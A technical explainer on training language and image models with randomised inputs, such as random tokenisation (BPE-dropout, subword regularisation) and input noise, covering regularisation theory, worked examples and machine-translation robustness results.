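# Randomised inputs in training and robustness to perturbed inputs

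## How text and images reach a model, and what robustness means

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens rather than letters. Tokens are short strings of characters from a fixed list, and most texts can be split into them in more than one way. The software that prepares text for Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, splits the word "Tokens" into Tok and ens. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the sequence Tok, en, s spells the same word. The two versions look identical on a screen, but they are different inputs to the model, and ordinary training supplies only the two-token version.

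Training on randomised inputs is one way to loosen that dependence on a single version. Each time a training example comes up, the training program draws a new random form of it. For example, it may split a word in different places, add new noise to an image's pixels, or give a token a different position number. The question is whether a model trained this way becomes more reliable when its inputs are unusual or damaged. The results can be compared with classical theory, which predicts that small random noise in training acts much like the Tikhonov penalty, a term that penalises outputs for reacting strongly to small input changes. A harder test than random damage is to have an opponent look for the change that does the most harm.

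### From characters to tokens

A program called the tokeniser cuts text into pieces, called tokens, from a list of permitted pieces called the vocabulary. Every token has an integer ID, which the model uses to look up an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token in all later computation. The IDs carry no information about spelling. Two tokens that share five letters may have IDs thousands apart, and the model has to learn any similarity between their embeddings.

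Most of that learning happens in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with their answers.

Most current language models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding (BPE), as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Broken Tokens?*. BPE began as a compression algorithm. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to translation systems, which had fixed vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle new ones.

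The training text consists of four words: low, lowest, newer, wider. BPE splits each into characters and adds an end-of-word mark, written here as a dot. It then counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, records the merge in a merge table, and counts again. In this text several pairs tie at two occurrences, so a fixed rule has to choose between them. After four merges no pair occurs more than once, and the table is complete.

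To cut a new word, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in order of priority, which is the order in which BPE learned them. The word "lower" is not among the four training words:

| Merge | "lower" after the merge |
|---|---|
| (start) | l, o, w, e, r, · |
| r and · become r· | l, o, w, e, r· |
| l and o become lo | lo, w, e, r· |
| lo and w become low | low, e, r· |
| e and r· become er· | low, er· |

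This splits a word that BPE had never processed into two pieces, a stem and an ending. Real tokenisers work the same way with far longer merge tables (Sennrich and his co-authors used 59,500 merges in one setting), and modern ones usually start from bytes instead of characters.

### One string, many segmentations

BPE never deletes anything from its vocabulary. The symbols lo and r· remain valid tokens after BPE uses them to build low and er·, and so do the single letters. "Lower" with its end mark can therefore also appear as lo, w, er· or as l, o, w, e, r·. There are nine possibilities in all, because "low" and the ending can each be spelled in three ways.

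The tokeniser's fixed rules produce the canonical segmentation of a text. Any other sequence of vocabulary tokens that spells the same text is a non-canonical segmentation. So "lower" has one canonical and eight non-canonical segmentations under the toy vocabulary.

A word of n letters can be split into pieces in at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, because each of the n − 1 gaps between letters either holds a cut or does not. For a ten-letter word that is 2⁹ = 512. Only splits whose pieces are all in the model's vocabulary are allowed. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of "revolution" with a vocabulary of single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution", which allows only nine of the 512 splits.

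Real vocabularies are much less sparse. Geh and colleagues counted 52 segmentations of "Tokens" under Llama 2's vocabulary. Six letters allow at most 2⁵ = 32, but the tokeniser presumably puts a marker for the preceding space before the word, which makes seven symbols. The number of segmentations multiplies with each additional word, and the one-paragraph abstract of their paper has more than 10²⁶⁷.

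### What a misspelling does to the input

Swapping two letters in "lower" gives "lowre", which the tokeniser splits into low, r, e and the end mark. The e now separates r from the end mark, so they can't merge into r·, and er· can't form without r·. The swap would barely slow a human reader, but it turns two familiar tokens into four, three of which are single symbols.

The same thing happens in widely used models. According to *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o has a single token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", and Llama 3.2's tokeniser splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". None of these pieces has the ID of "doctor", so the model doesn't receive the embedding that normally represents the word. It has to infer the word from pieces it has rarely seen in that combination. Even harmless variation requires some of this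 work. In GPT-4, variants of "strawberry" get different token sequences, and a model must learn to associate all of them with one word and one spelling (*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, 2026).

A typo thus changes both the letters and the number and kind of tokens. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes a way to separate these effects. It compares a misspelt input, such as "a youneg swan" (a, you, neg, swan), with a correctly spelt control split into the same number of tokens (a, y, oung, swan). Any difference in how the model processes the two cannot come from the extra token.

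It is less clear how much of the harm comes from the broken tokens alone. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better on inputs where every word is a single token than on inputs with at least one split word, such as "Ostriches" (O, str, ich, es). This suggests that splitting itself does harm, but BPE mostly splits rare words, which may be harder for other reasons.

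*TokSuite* comes closer to a controlled test. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models with the same architecture, starting values and sources of data, differing only in the tokeniser, and tested them on simple questions that native speakers had altered in realistic ways. With typos, scanning errors and similar noise, the models lost on average 15% of their accuracy in English and 21% in the other four languages. One model used ByT5's tokeniser, which treats every byte as a token, so a typo cannot break up larger tokens. If fragmentation caused all the harm, this model should have lost much less accuracy than the others. Outside English it did somewhat better than average, losing 18%. On English typos it lost 17%, against an average of 15%. The test sets are small and a two-point gap means little, but the English result shows no advantage. Some of the harm from a typo seems to come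 from the wrong letters themselves.

Increasing a model's size makes it a little more robust. In *Tokenization Falling Short*, Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) found that larger models handle typos better but are still affected by them. *TokSuite* later compared three model sizes, and noise was the only kind of perturbation where size made a visible difference.

A digital image reaches a model as a grid of numbers, usually three brightness values per pixel. Darkening a pixel slightly makes its values slightly smaller, so a small change to the image is still small, at least when it enters the model. Text tokens cannot be changed by small amounts in this way.

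### What a random scheme can change

Some schemes alter only the representation of a text. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) give the example of splitting "probable" into "prob" and "able", and stress that every byte of the prompt stays the same. Other schemes of this kind change position numbers. A model usually receives each token with a number for its place in the sequence, and a scheme might number three tokens 4, 9 and 17 instead of 1, 2 and 3, which preserves their order.

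Other schemes, such as typos and pixel noise, alter the content, which can destroy information. Swapping two letters turns "from" into "form", and enough noise makes a photograph unrecognisable. Some loss of accuracy is then unavoidable, and a model may even be right to answer differently. Changing only the segmentation loses no information. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) bases its whole evaluation on this fact. The canonical, random and letter-by-letter versions of a text all decode to the same string, so any change in the output comes from the segmentation.

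A typo involves both kinds of perturbation, since it changes the content and, as a side effect, the segmentation. It is therefore reasonable to hope that training on random segmentations will help a model handle misspelt text. But the model would have to carry over what it learned from one kind of perturbation to the other, and that needs to be tested experimentally.

Randomness can be applied during training, at prediction, or both. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) skips merges at random during training and switches the randomness off for prediction, so the finished model works on canonical text and takes about as much compute to run as before. Jain and colleagues instead take models that had no such training, give them several random segmentations of the same prompt, and compare the answers, which requires one run per segmentation. An image classifier can use randomness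 at both stages if it is trained on noisy pictures and its predictions for several noisy copies of each new picture are then combined by vote.

Randomising a training example anew each time it is used shows the model many forms of it. If the example is randomised only once and the result is stored, the model sees one fixed form, which it can get used to just as it would have got used to the original.

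### Clean, average-case and worst-case performance

Clean performance is performance on unperturbed inputs, which for text means text with canonical segmentation. Average-case robustness is performance when perturbations are drawn at random from a stated distribution. Worst-case robustness, or adversarial robustness, is performance when each input carries the most damaging perturbation within a stated limit, such as a maximum number of extra cuts or a maximum change per pixel.

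Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with 512 permitted segmentations, and a model answers all 100 correctly in canonical form, so its clean accuracy is 100%. For 90 of the questions, 5 of the 512 segmentations lead the model to a wrong answer, while the other 10 questions have no such segmentations. If a tester draws one segmentation per question uniformly at random, the expected accuracy is 1 − 0.9 × 5/512, or 99.1%. If an opponent chooses the segmentations, the model fails all 90 vulnerable questions and its accuracy is 10%.

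More random testing would be a poor way to discover this, because fifty random draws on a vulnerable question include none of the five bad segmentations 61% of the time.

The numbers above are invented, but a real experiment found the same pattern. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on letter-level word puzzles, using only canonical text. The model scored 94.0% on clean inputs, about 64% on uniformly random segmentations, and 6.1% on segmentations picked by a search procedure.

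Average-case accuracy is the mean of the model's success over the permitted versions of each input, and worst-case accuracy is the minimum. The minimum cannot exceed the mean, so high worst-case accuracy guarantees high average-case accuracy over the same perturbations, but not the reverse.

The minimum is hard to measure because nobody can try 10²⁶⁷ segmentations. Experimenters instead use a search that tries small changes and keeps the most harmful. This search can miss the true worst case, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and a stronger attack may give a lower figure.

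Some authors also use "robustness" to mean stability, or how little a model's outputs shift under small input changes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) separates this from resistance to the worst attack. A model can be perfectly stable in this sense while giving the same wrong answer to every version of a question.

Other measures fall between the average and the worst case. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) estimate a limit that a network's error under random noise should stay below with high probability. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) train image classifiers to withstand most perturbations instead of all, arguing that guarding against the worst case can reduce ordinary accuracy too much.

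Protection against worst-case perturbations sometimes extends to average ones. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) cites several image studies in which techniques against chosen perturbations also helped with random ones. Random training has to work in the other direction, from the average case to the worst, and the invented example illustrates the difficulty. A model that trains on one of the vulnerable questions ten times, with a fresh uniform segmentation each time, has only a 9% chance of meeting any of the five segmentations that break it. Its protection against those it doesn't meet depends on what it can generalise from the harmless ones.

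## What regularisation theory predicts for training on noisy inputs

Researchers trained neural networks on noisy inputs well before anyone randomised the segmentation of text. If an input looks slightly different each time it appears, the network has trouble fitting each training example exactly, so it often does better on new examples. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input Data* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) describes training on noisy inputs as replacing the target with a smoothed version of it. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) derives the penalty on the training loss that has the same effect as noisy inputs when the noise is small.

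### Bishop's derivation

A model f turns an input x, a list of numbers, into a single number f(x). Its training loss is the squared error (f(x) − y)², where y is the correct answer. Each time the training program uses an example, it adds a new random number to every coordinate of x. These random numbers are independent, with mean zero and variance s², and ε is the list of them.

For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives the output on the noisy input:

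f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ∇f·ε + ½ εᵀHε

The gradient ∇f lists the slope of the output in each input coordinate. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives, which measure how the function curves. Now subtract y and square, writing r for the clean error f(x) − y. Up to second order in the noise, this leaves:

r² + 2r ∇f·ε + (∇f·ε)² + r εᵀHε

The last step is to average over the noise. Because ε has mean zero, 2r ∇f·ε averages to zero. Products of two different coordinates also average to zero, while each squared coordinate averages to s². The result is:

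expected loss ≈ r² + s² (|∇f|² + r·tr H)

Here |∇f|² is the sum of the squared slopes, and tr H, the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of its diagonal entries. The r² term is the clean loss, and s²|∇f|² is the Tikhonov penalty on steep functions.

The curvature term r·tr H can be negative, so a model that overshoots can lower it by bending its function downwards, which has nothing to do with smoothness. Bishop's main result is that this term drops out at the minimum of the loss. With a flexible model and plenty of data, the best f(x) is the average of the correct answers for inputs at x, plus a correction of order s². The errors at x therefore average to order s², even if individual errors are large. Multiplying by the s² in front of the bracket makes the term of order s⁴, which is negligible for small noise.

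The term also vanishes if the model is linear, because H is then zero, or if the model fits every training point exactly, the case *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) considers. A model halfway through training, or one with few examples, may meet none of these conditions. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) warned in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* that the curvature term could then push training towards a poor solution.

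Their experiments suggest that it did little harm in practice. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a plain network misclassified 1.82% of the test images. Adding noise reduced this to 1.33%, and an explicit penalty on the slopes, without noise, reduced it to 1.31%, a difference of two images out of 10,000. On the smaller USPS digit set, both methods scored 4.85%, against 5.74% for the plain network. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights helped less on both sets.

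### Linear and logistic regression

In linear regression the model is f(x) = β·x, a weighted sum of the inputs. Its slopes are the weights β everywhere and it has no curvature, so the expansion is exact for noise of any size:

expected loss = (β·x − y)² + s²|β|²

This is ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks weights towards zero to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. Adding noise to the inputs and averaging over the noise gives exactly the same weights.

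Classification usually needs a different loss. Logistic regression passes β·x through an S-shaped curve to get a probability p that the answer is "yes", and trains on the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, showed that this loss splits into two parts. One part contains the label and is linear in β·x, so noise with mean zero leaves its average unchanged. The other part is log(1 + e^(β·x)), which contains no label and curves upwards, so noise always raises its average. The increase is the exact penalty. For small noise it is roughly

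½ s²|β|² × the sum of p(1 − p) over the training examples.

The factor p(1 − p) makes the penalty adaptive. It is 0.25 for an example with a predicted probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 for one with a predicted probability of 0.01 or 0.99. Large weights therefore add little to the penalty if they lead to confident predictions.

Wager and his co-authors were mainly interested in dropout, which sets each input feature to zero with probability δ and scales up the survivors so that the average stays the same. In a text classifier whose features are words, this amounts to deleting random words from each document. The penalty on a single weight βⱼ is then roughly

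½ · δ/(1 − δ) · βⱼ² × the sum of p(1 − p)xⱼ² over the training examples.

If a word is absent from a document, its xⱼ is zero and the document adds nothing to the penalty on that word's weight. A rare word can therefore have a large weight with little penalty, provided the model is confident whenever the word appears. In a simulation with 50 rare but useful features and 1,000 useless ones, dropout correctly classified 73% of the examples with an active useful feature, against 66% for a ridge penalty. Over all examples the difference was smaller, 55% against 53%, because most of them contained no useful feature.

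### Deep networks

Bishop's argument describes the minimum of the loss, which a deep network may never reach. In *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) derived a penalty that applies during training, for networks that receive noise at the input and at every hidden layer. For squared loss, the penalty adds up the squared slopes of the output with respect to each noisy layer. For log loss, it weights the slopes by the model's uncertainty and does not depend on the labels, as in logistic regression.

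They then compared this penalty with the rest of the noise's effect on the loss. The penalty was larger in all 250 randomly initialised networks they tried, and stayed larger over the first hundred training steps. Networks trained with the penalty instead of noise had nearly the same test loss throughout training as networks trained with noise. The slope penalty seems to account for most of the noise's effect on these networks, which were small by current standards.

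Wikner, Harvey and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics*, found the same kind of agreement in a harder setting. Their networks forecast a chaotic system by feeding each prediction back in as the next input, so small errors can build up. Without regularisation, the forecasts became unstable. Adding noise during training stabilised them, as did a fixed penalty that approximates the average effect of many small noise draws.

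Noise can also influence which of several equivalent solutions a deep network ends up with. Ginsburg (2020), in *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima*, studied a model that multiplies a chain of single weights together, so many combinations of weights give the same product. Both noise and a penalty on weight size moved training towards combinations of similar-sized weights. Combinations with the same product make identical predictions, so this effect cannot by itself make a model more robust.

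### When the random versions are far apart

The Taylor expansion needs two inputs whose difference is small, but the difference between two segmentations is often undefined. Under the toy vocabulary from the previous section, "lower" can reach the model as low, er· or as l, o, w, e, r·. The first is a list of two embeddings and the second a list of five, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. The longer segmentation also raises the position number of every later token.

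The problem remains even when two segmentations have the same number of tokens, such as lo, w, er· and low, e, r·. Changing one into the other means swapping whole embeddings, which may lie far apart, so the model's slope at one is a poor guide to its output at the other.

For squared loss there is an exact formula that avoids slopes altogether. Let z be a random version of the input and f̄ the model's average output over all versions. The error on one version is f(z) − y, which equals (f̄ − y) + (f(z) − f̄). Squaring this sum gives a cross term, but the deviations from an average themselves average to zero, so the cross term disappears:

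expected loss = (f̄ − y)² + variance of f(z)

Suppose the correct output is 1 and the model gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on three equally likely segmentations. The average output is 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09, and the variance of the outputs is about 0.047. Their sum, about 0.137, equals the average of the three squared errors, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36.

The formula holds for pixel noise, position numbers and segmentations. For small noise it reduces to Bishop's result. The variance becomes s²|∇f|², and the curvature term comes from the difference between the average output and the output on the clean input.

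That drift matters more when the noise is lopsided. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) analyses impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. A white pixel can only get darker, so the noise doesn't average to zero, and a term that vanishes in Bishop's derivation remains. This term is largest for black and white pixels and zero for mid-grey ones. Random segmentation is probably lopsided too, since it tends to cut text into more pieces than the canonical rules do. The formula treats the canonical segmentation as just one version among many, weighted by the probability the scheme gives it.

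Language models train on log loss. Disagreement between a model's predictions on different versions of an input still increases this loss, but variance is no longer the right measure of the increase. If two equally likely segmentations give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average probability is 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.69. The average of the two log losses is 1.20, so the disagreement adds 0.51. If the 0.1 fell to 0.001, the average log loss would rise to 3.51, while the average squared error would rise only from 0.41 to 0.50. Log loss therefore penalises a model much more than squared error does for the versions on which it fails badly.

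The average log loss over noisy inputs also splits exactly into two terms. The first is the log loss of an average prediction, formed by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The second measures how far the individual predictions lie from this average, and it does not depend on the label. In logistic regression with zero-mean noise, the second term is exactly the penalty that Wager and his co-authors found.

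Both splits assume that the correct answer stays the same across versions, which is true when a model classifies a text. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of the text it reads, so a new segmentation changes the answers as well as the inputs. The formulas therefore cover only part of the effect.

### A worked example

The smallest model has one input and one weight. Let the true relation be y = x + e, so the true slope is 1, and the input x and label error e each have variance 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the squared inputs of the n training examples average exactly 1.

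Without input noise, the estimated slope b is 1 on average, with variance 1/n. Input noise of variance 0.25 adds 0.25b² to the loss, which divides the estimate by 1.25. The estimate is then 0.8 on average, and its variance falls to 0.64/n.

The excess error of a model is its error beyond the label variance of 1, which no model can remove. On clean inputs, the excess error is the average of (1 − b)². This is 1/n without noise in training and 0.04 + 0.64/n with it, where 0.04 is (1 − 0.8)².

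If the test inputs also carry noise of variance 0.25, each prediction shifts by b times that noise, which adds 0.25b² to the excess error. The total excess error is then 0.25 + 1.25/n after training without noise and 0.20 + 0.80/n after training with it.

| Training examples | Clean test, trained without noise | Clean test, trained with noise | Noisy test, trained without noise | Noisy test, trained with noise |
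|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.563 | 0.400 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.389 | 0.289 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.208 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.040 | 0.250 | 0.200 |

Training with noise no longer helps on clean inputs once there are nine training examples, and with more than nine it makes the model worse. The model trained with noise still does better on noisy inputs, whatever the number of training examples.

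### Four predictions

Training with noise should improve performance on clean inputs less as the training set grows, and can eventually harm it. Noise makes the estimate less variable but biases it. More data also reduces variability, so the benefit of noise shrinks while the bias remains. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) measured this for image classifiers by asking how many extra real images would have helped as much as random alterations did. One scheme, TrivialAug, combines random changes of colour or geometry with flips and crops. With 50,000 training images it was worth about 100,000 more, but its value fell quickly as the training set grew, and they concluded that such strong alterations hurt performance when the training set is large. Mirror-image flips were worth less at first but kept their value for longer. Machine translation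 allows a similar comparison for text because its training corpora vary so much in size.

The reversal might be milder for segmentation than for noise, because random segmentation preserves all the information in the text. In the worked example, noise destroys information about x, so an error of 0.04 remains even with unlimited data. With random segmentation, a sufficiently flexible model could in principle give the same correct answer for every version, and neither part of the variance formula would then add to its error. Any lasting loss on clean text would have to come from limits on the model's capacity or training.

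Second, the theory predicts that gains on inputs resembling the training noise will persist however much data there is. In the example, the gap of 0.20 against 0.25 is permanent because a model never learns from clean data how to handle noisy inputs. Geiping and his co-authors saw something similar when they tested their classifiers on images with common corruptions, where strong random alterations helped more than even a large number of additional clean images.

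Third, training with noise should protect only against perturbations in the directions that the noise covers. If the example had a second input with no noise added, its weight would not be penalised. The more the noise varies in a direction, the larger the penalty on the slope in that direction. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) applies this to decoding speech from brain recordings. The method adds mixtures of artefact signals to the training inputs, which makes the decoder less sensitive in the directions where such artefacts vary most.

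For discrete schemes, the corresponding limit is the support, the set of versions that the scheme can produce. The training loss has no terms for versions outside this set. If a scheme only splits correctly spelt words in different ways, typos are outside its support.

Finally, an intermediate noise strength should work best. In the worked example, the best variance for clean performance is 1/n, which is 0.25 with four examples and 0.01 with a hundred. For the noisy test it is 0.25 + 1.25/n, which approaches the test noise variance as n grows. Extreme noise pushes the slope to zero and makes the model useless. In *Affinity and Diversity*, Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020) rotated training images by 60 degrees with probabilities from 10% to 90%, and found that test accuracy was highest at an intermediate probability.

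They also found that switching the alterations off partway through training often helps. Turning every image upside down throughout training cut test accuracy by almost 50%, but doing so for only the first third of training left accuracy slightly above the baseline. In the example, the slope can return to 1 during a final stretch of training on clean data.

None of this guarantees good behaviour on worst-case inputs, because a rare version contributes very little to the variance. Among 512 equally likely segmentations, a variance of only 0.001 still allows one segmentation to shift the output by about 0.7 from the average, which is enough to reverse most yes-or-no decisions. A real paragraph has so many more segmentations that a small variance rules out practically nothing. The slope penalty has a similar gap, since it controls the function only at the training points, and Rifai et al. point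 out that a function can be flat at a point and steep just beside it. For images, too, a perturbation chosen by an opponent can do far more damage than random noise of the same size.

### Fresh noise and fixed copies

Bishop's analysis assumes that new noise is added each time an example is presented. Reed and his co-authors had already noted that training this way needs many more presentations of the data to average out the noise. Adding noise once and storing the result would take less computation.

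In the worked example, training on a stored noisy copy of the data also leads to a slope of 0.8 when n is large, because the noise averages out across examples instead of across repetitions. But the particular noise in the copy makes the estimate more variable. If the noise is Gaussian and n is not too small, the excess error on clean inputs is about 0.04 + 0.91/n, compared with 0.04 + 0.64/n for fresh noise. That is worse than training without noise for any n above two, so a fixed copy loses the gain on clean inputs. It keeps much of the protection on noisy inputs, where the figure is about 0.20 + 1.14/n, compared with 0.25 + 1.25/n for a model trained without noise.

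A flexible model, unlike one with a single weight, can memorise a separate answer for each stored input. If each example has only one noisy version, there is no variance across versions for the loss to penalise, so training doesn't constrain how the model behaves around the stored input.

Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, calculated how the number of stored noisy copies of each training example affects memorisation in a two-layer network where only the second layer is trained. Without noise, the network can fit n examples exactly once it has about n adjustable weights. With ten noisy copies of each example, it needs about 10n. As the number of copies grows without limit, the noise comes to act like a ridge penalty that weighs some directions more than others, and in their simulations 180 copies already came close to that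 limit. The calculation rests on a conjecture that they checked by simulation but did not prove.

Experiments with images mostly agree. Gontijo-Lopes et al. compared fresh alterations with alterations applied once to the whole training set. Fixed alterations did worse than fresh ones in every case, and worse than no alteration in almost every case, with the few exceptions falling within the margin of error. Geiping et al. likewise found that replacing each image with a single TrivialAug copy lowered accuracy on ordinary test images but greatly improved it on corrupted ones, as in the worked example.

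Fixed copies work better when there are several of them or when the originals stay in the training set. In the same experiments by Geiping and his co-authors, two or four stored versions per image brought large gains. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) reports that when original images made up at least half of the training set, a fixed altered copy improved accuracy nearly as much as a new image. Most of the benefit of fresh randomisation may therefore come from the first few versions.

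Drawing a fresh random segmentation each time matters more when a model trains on the same text repeatedly. If a text appears only once in pretraining, a stored random segmentation is equivalent to a fresh one, and common words are still split in many ways across different texts. Fine-tuning often goes through a small set of examples several times, so a fixed random segmentation gives the model the same opportunity to memorise as a fixed noisy image does.

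## Random word segmentation in machine translation

Much of the early evidence on random segmentation comes from machine translation, in which a model reads a sentence in one language (the source) and writes it in another (the target). Translation suits these experiments because its training sets range from a hundred thousand sentence pairs to many millions, so experimenters can check how the benefit of random segmentation changes with the amount of data. They can also easily add misspellings to the source text to test robustness.

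### Sampling from a unigram model

BPE produces only one segmentation of a text. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) therefore introduced a tokeniser that can sample different segmentations. Its unigram language model gives each piece in the vocabulary a probability and treats the pieces as independent, so the probability of a segmentation is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. For example, if "low" has a probability of 0.01, "er" 0.02, "lo" 0.005 and "w" 0.01, then splitting "lower" into "low" and "er" has a probability of 0.0002, and splitting it into "lo", "w" and "er" has a probability of 0.000001. The most probable segmentation, here "low" and "er", is the canonical one.

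To find the vocabulary, the program starts with a long list of single characters and frequent strings. It estimates the probabilities of these pieces that make the training text most likely, then calculates how much less likely the text would be without each piece. It discards the least useful pieces, about a fifth of the list, and repeats the process until the list is short enough. It never discards single characters, so the tokeniser can always spell a word out letter by letter.

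Two settings control the sampling. The first, l, is the number of top-ranked segmentations that the sampler chooses from. Kudo used either 64 or no limit. The second, α, is the power to which the sampler raises each segmentation's probability before rescaling the results to add up to one. In the example, the first split is 200 times as likely as the second when α is 1, 14 times as likely when α is 0.5, and 1.7 times as likely when α is 0.1. When α is 0, all candidates are equally likely.

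The training loss is an average over segmentations of both sentences:

loss = average of −log P(y | x) over random segmentations x of the source and y of the target

A sentence has too many segmentations to compute this average exactly, so the training program draws one pair of segmentations for each update and relies on many updates to average out the randomness. The previous section's analysis of average log loss applies to the source side but not to the target side, where a new segmentation also changes the correct answer.

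Translation researchers usually measure quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that compares a model's output with a human translation. BLEU calculates the share of the output's single words that also occur in the human translation, does the same for two-, three- and four-word sequences, combines the four shares into one number, and lowers it if the output is too short. Scores vary widely between languages and test sets, so comparing them is of little use unless they come from the same test.

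With small training sets of 133,000 to 440,000 sentence pairs, Kudo's sampling improved on ordinary BPE by 1.0 to 2.7 BLEU. With 15 million English-Czech pairs, translation into Czech improved by only 0.2 BLEU, which was not statistically significant.

Kudo also had the models translate 64 segmentations of each source sentence and keep the translation with the best score. From Czech to English, this lowered BLEU from 28.8 to 25.8 for a model trained without sampling, but by only 0.4 for a model trained with sampling. Random segmentation in training thus protected the models against other segmentations at test time, which is the least we would expect from the theory.

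The gains were larger on text unlike the training data. The English-to-Czech model improved by 0.2 on ordinary test text, but by 1.9 on web pages and 2.7 on patents. Some of this may be due to the change of tokeniser, because Kudo compared BPE with the unigram tokeniser plus sampling and did not test the unigram tokeniser alone on these texts. On ordinary text, however, the two tokenisers did about equally well without sampling.

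### Dropping merges

Provilkov and colleagues found a simpler way to randomise segmentation while keeping the BPE vocabulary and merge table. They illustrate it with the word "unrelated". Ordinary BPE starts with the word's nine letters and merges r with e, a with t, e with d, and u with n. It then builds "ated", "rel" and "related", and finally joins "un" and "related" into a single token.

BPE-dropout follows the same procedure, except that at each step it drops each available merge with probability p. The tokeniser then applies the highest-priority merge that remains. Dropped merges become available again at the next step. The process stops when a step leaves no merges to apply.

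A skipped merge often happens one step later, with no effect on the result. Sometimes, though, another merge uses one of the same tokens first. In one run on "unrelated", the tokeniser skips the merge of "e" and "d", and "at" then merges with the "e" to form "ate", so "ed" can no longer form. The word ends up as "u-n-relate-d". Other runs give "un-relat-ed" and "un-rel-ated".

With p = 0 the procedure is ordinary BPE, and with p = 1 it splits every word into single letters. Provilkov and colleagues used p = 0.1 in training for most languages and p = 0 at test. For Chinese and Japanese they needed p = 0.6 to lengthen sentences by about a quarter, as p = 0.1 does in English. On 500,000 English-French pairs, p = 0.1 gave the best translations. Models trained with very high values of p could not translate at all, because they had learned from text split almost into letters and were then tested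 on ordinary BPE tokens. These results agree with the prediction that an intermediate noise strength works best.

BPE-dropout beat ordinary BPE in all twelve translation directions, by 0.5 to 2.4 BLEU. It was significantly better than Kudo's method in eight directions and worse in one, English to Japanese.

### Translating misspelt text

To test robustness, Provilkov and colleagues deleted, inserted or replaced one character in each source word with a probability of 10%. They had added no misspellings to the training text. They chose large training sets because random segmentation improves the translation of unaltered text only slightly when there is that much data.

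| Direction and training pairs | Clean: BPE | Clean: BPE-dropout | Misspelt: BPE | Misspelt: BPE-dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 4.5 million | 27.41 | 28.01 | 24.45 | 26.03 |
| German to English, 4.5 million | 32.69 | 34.19 | 29.71 | 32.03 |
| English to French, 4 million | 33.38 | 33.85 | 30.30 | 32.13 |
| English to French, 16 million | 34.37 | 34.82 | 31.23 | 32.94 |

In the last row, misspellings lower the BPE model's score by 3.14 BLEU and the BPE-dropout model's by 1.88. Across the four rows, training with BPE-dropout makes this drop 28% to 44% smaller.

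Strictly, theory gives no reason to expect this, because BPE-dropout only re-splits the words in the training text and never produces these misspellings. But it does train the model on the kind of small tokens that typos produce. A model trained on "lower" split as low, e, r· has learned to process "low" next to loose fragments, which should help with the typo "lowre" from the first section. More than half of the loss remains in every row, which is unsurprising if the wrong letters are themselves harmful.

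Because the misspellings were random, the test measures only average-case robustness.

### What happens with more data

The first prediction from theory was that the benefit on clean text shrinks as the training set grows and may turn into a loss. Provilkov and colleagues trained models on English-French subsets of five sizes, with dropout on the source only or on both sides:

| Sentence pairs | BPE | Dropout on source | Dropout on both sides |
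|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 26.94 | 27.98 (+1.04) | 28.40 (+1.46) |
| 500,000 | 29.28 | 30.12 (+0.84) | 29.89 (+0.61) |
| 1 million | 30.53 | 31.09 (+0.56) | 31.23 (+0.70) |
| 4 million | 33.38 | 33.89 (+0.51) | 33.85 (+0.47) |
| 16 million | 34.37 | 34.82 (+0.45) | 33.66 (−0.71) |

The source-only gain roughly halves between 250,000 and one million pairs, then falls only from 0.56 to 0.45 as the data grow sixteenfold. It shows no sign of becoming a loss, which fits the argument that re-splitting a source sentence destroys no information and so need not do lasting harm.

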